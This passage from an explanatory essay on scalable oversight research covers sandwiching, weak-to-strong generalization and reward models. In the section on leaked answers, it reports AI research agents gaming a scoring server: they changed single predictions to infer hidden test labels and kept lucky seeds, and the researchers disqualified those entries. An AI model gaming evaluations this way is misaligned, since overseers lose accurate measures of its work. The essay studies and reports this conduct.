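| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The headline improvement of 54% is for structured questions over free conversation for Gemini, where free conversation did worse than asking nothing. Structured questions improved on the coding tools by 39% for GPT-5, 19% for Gemini and 4% for Claude.

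In these tests, language models filled both human roles. A Qwen3 model did the scoring, and DeepSeek-R1 played the non-expert with the hidden document in its instructions. DeepSeek-R1 could therefore identify the right option whenever one appeared, which is much easier than choosing with only a vague idea of the site. The simulated user matched human annotators' choices on 67.7% of test replies, close to the 72.2% agreement between annotators, but the annotators had the document too. One hired non-expert completed ten cases, and the scores again rose as the questions continued.

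Zhou, Xi and colleagues also trained the questioning model by reinforcement learning. When GPT-5 wrote the documents, a reward that only penalised questions the simulated user didn't care about raised the score from 0.616 to 0.629. A reward that also used the hidden document raised it to 0.659. Only the 0.629 score is an estimate of what training could achieve without an expert, since the second method had access to the answers.

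### Weak teachers and strong students

A small model can also take the non-expert's place, which makes experiments much faster. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used this procedure:

1. Train a small model, the teacher, on correct labels, and have it label new examples.
2. Train a large model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.
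4. Score all three on test examples whose labels played no part in the training.

The result is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher gets 60% right, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is (70 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had been trained on correct labels. The hope is that a large model can already do much of what the task requires, so that even poor labels are enough to indicate which of its abilities to use.

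Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language classification tasks, on chess puzzles and on reward modelling, where the models had to predict which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred. On the language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap between teacher and ceiling. The reward models usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, recovering 10% of the gap puts the student at 62%. The share recovered rose by 10 to 20 percentage points when the student first learned to write text like the answers in the dataset, which needs no preference labels. The researchers measured only accuracy and did not train a policy on any of these rewards. Accuracy alone is a poor guide to the results of such training.

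When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell within a single pass through the data, as it began to copy the teacher's mistakes. Stopping training at peak accuracy would have added about 5 percentage points to the recovery in reward modelling. But finding the peak requires the withheld labels, so Burns and colleagues did not count this as a valid method.

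### Preferences from a different dataset

A student may also learn the habits of one dataset instead of what people generally prefer. Le, Cao and colleagues tested this in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (May 2026), using three datasets about helpful answers and three about harmless ones. They trained teachers and students on one dataset, then tested them on unused examples from it and on the other two datasets of the same kind. The models came from the Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters for the teachers and 8 billion for the students.

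The table shows the accuracy of the Llama models trained on HelpSteer3. The last column gives the accuracy of a strong model trained on correct labels from that row's dataset.

| Tested on | Teacher | Student | Strong model, correct HelpSteer3 labels | Strong model, correct labels from the test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.0% | 75.7% | 79.3% | 79.3% |
| UltraFeedback | 63.9% | 68.7% | 73.5% | 77.3% |
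| Anthropic Helpful | 53.0% | 54.4% | 61.0% | 72.6% |

The student was less than 4 points below the ceiling on HelpSteer3, but on Anthropic Helpful it was 18 points below a model trained for that dataset and barely better than guessing. Across all datasets and both model families, students trained in the standard way were 1.0 point below the ceiling on familiar data and 6.4 points below on unfamiliar data.

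Weak labels caused little of that shortfall. Strong models trained on correct labels from the wrong dataset were already 5.2 points below the ceiling, and using a weak teacher widened the gap by another 1.2. Le and colleagues propose a penalty that keeps the student's internal representations close to those of the original model. It reduced the 1.2-point loss to 0.2 but did not address the 5.2-point gap. The study can't show which difference between the datasets matters most, because they differ in many ways. For example, preferred answers average 389 tokens (pieces of words) in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful, and the annotators followed different rules.

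The students kept their lead over their teachers on unfamiliar data. According to the published accuracies, students trained in the standard way beat their teachers by an average of 1.2 points on familiar data and 2.4 points on unfamiliar data, where they were ahead in 22 of 24 comparisons. The teachers were also less accurate on unfamiliar data. A developer who chose the student over the teacher would usually have been right, but would have been wrong to expect the student to be as accurate on unfamiliar data as on familiar data.

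These results also show that PGR is hard to interpret without the three accuracies used to calculate it. On one harmlessness dataset, the Qwen teacher scored 87.97% and the ceiling model 88.05%. A student trained with a variant of the standard method scored 89.20%, so its PGR was 1.23/0.08, or about 15. A gain of little more than a point produced this high PGR because the teacher and ceiling model had almost the same accuracy. The student also beat the ceiling model, whose score reflects only one way of training on correct labels and is not an upper limit.

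### Answers that leak through the score

Withholding labels from the training data isn't enough if researchers can score their methods as often as they like. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 look for better weak-to-strong methods. On chat preferences, two of the researchers had reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23 after seven days of tuning earlier methods, and the agents reached 0.97 after five days.

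The agents never saw the test labels, but they could submit predictions to a server as many times as they wanted and get back a PGR each time. Suppose there are 1,000 test pairs, of which the teacher gets 600 right and the ceiling model 800. One more correct prediction adds 1/200, or 0.005, to the PGR. An agent that changes a single prediction can tell which label is correct by whether the score rises or falls. The agents did this for the examples they were least sure about. They also tried many random seeds and kept the luckiest. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the researchers disqualified the entries where they detected cheating.

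Tests on other tasks are better evidence, because the agents had not developed their methods on those tasks. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 at judging solutions to maths problems and 0.47 at judging code. The second-best reached 0.75 on maths but made results worse on code. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it improved accuracy by half a point, a gain that could be due to chance.

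### From checkable tasks to uncheckable ones

Sandwiching and weak-to-strong experiments both assume that a method that recovers answers researchers withheld will also work where no answers exist. Anthropic hopes, for example, that methods developed on "crisp" tasks with a clear score could later train AI systems to evaluate "fuzzier" research. There are several reasons to doubt that the assumption holds in general.

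Small models make different mistakes from people, and their mistakes may be harder for the student to copy. Suppose a teacher labels 100 comparisons and gets 60 right, and the ceiling is 90. A student that keeps the 60 correct labels and copies half of the 40 mistakes gets 80 right, for a PGR of 0.67. If it copies nine in ten of the mistakes, it gets 64 right, for a PGR of 0.13. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller students did. But language models learn from human writing, so a very capable one may be good at predicting human errors and could learn to reproduce them. The researchers suggest repeating the experiments with people, such as eight- or nine-year-old children, as the weak supervisors.

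The gap between supervisor and model may also be much larger in future than in today's experiments. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found larger improvements when the teacher and student were close in size. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, larger students had lower PGR on chess puzzles but higher PGR on language tasks, so there is no consistent trend to extrapolate.

The strong model's original training data may have included the answers, or something close to them, since practice exams and simple science questions are common on the web. If so, the weak labels only have to elicit answers that people already wrote down, which would not work for a question that nobody has answered. Burns and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by testing image recognition with a strong model that had been trained on pictures without labels. It still did much better than the weak model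 that supervised it, which is some evidence that leaked answers don't fully explain the strong model's advantage.

Finally, tasks with agreed answers may differ from tasks that depend on taste or values. Cotra wanted to study tasks with no simple automatic score, but experiments need a score, which pushes researchers towards multiple-choice questions. A commenter on Cotra's post objected that people largely agree on how to judge medical advice, so success there would not address disagreements about what is good. When people disagree about values, there may be no expert whose answer can serve as the ground truth.

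The available results give some support to this objection. Burns and colleagues' standard method generalised poorly on reward modelling, which depends on taste more than the other tasks they tested. In *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark that holds correctness constant and varies the style of the answers, the best of 24 reward models chose the preferred answer in only 70% of pairs. Recognising correct answers may therefore help little in predicting which of two correct answers someone will like.

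Wen and colleagues tested transfer from chat preferences to maths and code, so their results don't show whether a method developed on checkable tasks would work for preferences. Researchers could test that by developing a method only on maths and code, then scoring it once on preferences that a panel had considered carefully. A low score would be strong evidence against relying on the method where no answers exist. A high score would be encouraging, though the test could include only questions on which the panel agreed.

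### Answers for models that know more than experts

Expert labels become a worse standard as models improve. Suppose experts answer 100 two-option questions and get 10 wrong. A model that answers every question correctly would score only 90 against their labels, while a model that repeats the experts' mistakes would score 100. Leading models already match or exceed the estimated expert accuracy of 90% on MMLU, so repeating the 2022 experiment would require harder questions or a way to establish the correct answers without relying on expert opinion.

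Some domains can still supply answers for the final test, because checking an answer there does not require an expert to know it in advance. Wen and colleagues used maths problems with definite results and programs that have to pass tests. Games are another example. Cotra notes that the Go program AlphaGo Zero makes moves that top players may not recognise as good, yet the result shows who won. Software can also check a formal proof that few people could follow. Forecasts can be used too, since nobody knows the outcome during training and it can be checked later.

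In these domains, researchers have to withhold the means of checking as well as the answers. In the study by Wen and colleagues, agents on the coding task wrote and ran their own tests to find out which programs worked, without help from the teacher or the student. On the maths task, the agents noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct. Both shortcuts gave accurate labels, but neither would help to supervise a model on a question that nobody can check.

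For matters of taste, the best substitute for expert labels may be the same person's judgement under better conditions. QuALITY's questions were hard only because readers had five minutes, and a reader with an hour could answer them. Researchers could likewise train a reward model on people's quick reactions to two essays, then score it against the choices those people make after reading both carefully and hearing objections. Each person would then set their own standard, though somebody would still have to decide which conditions count as better.
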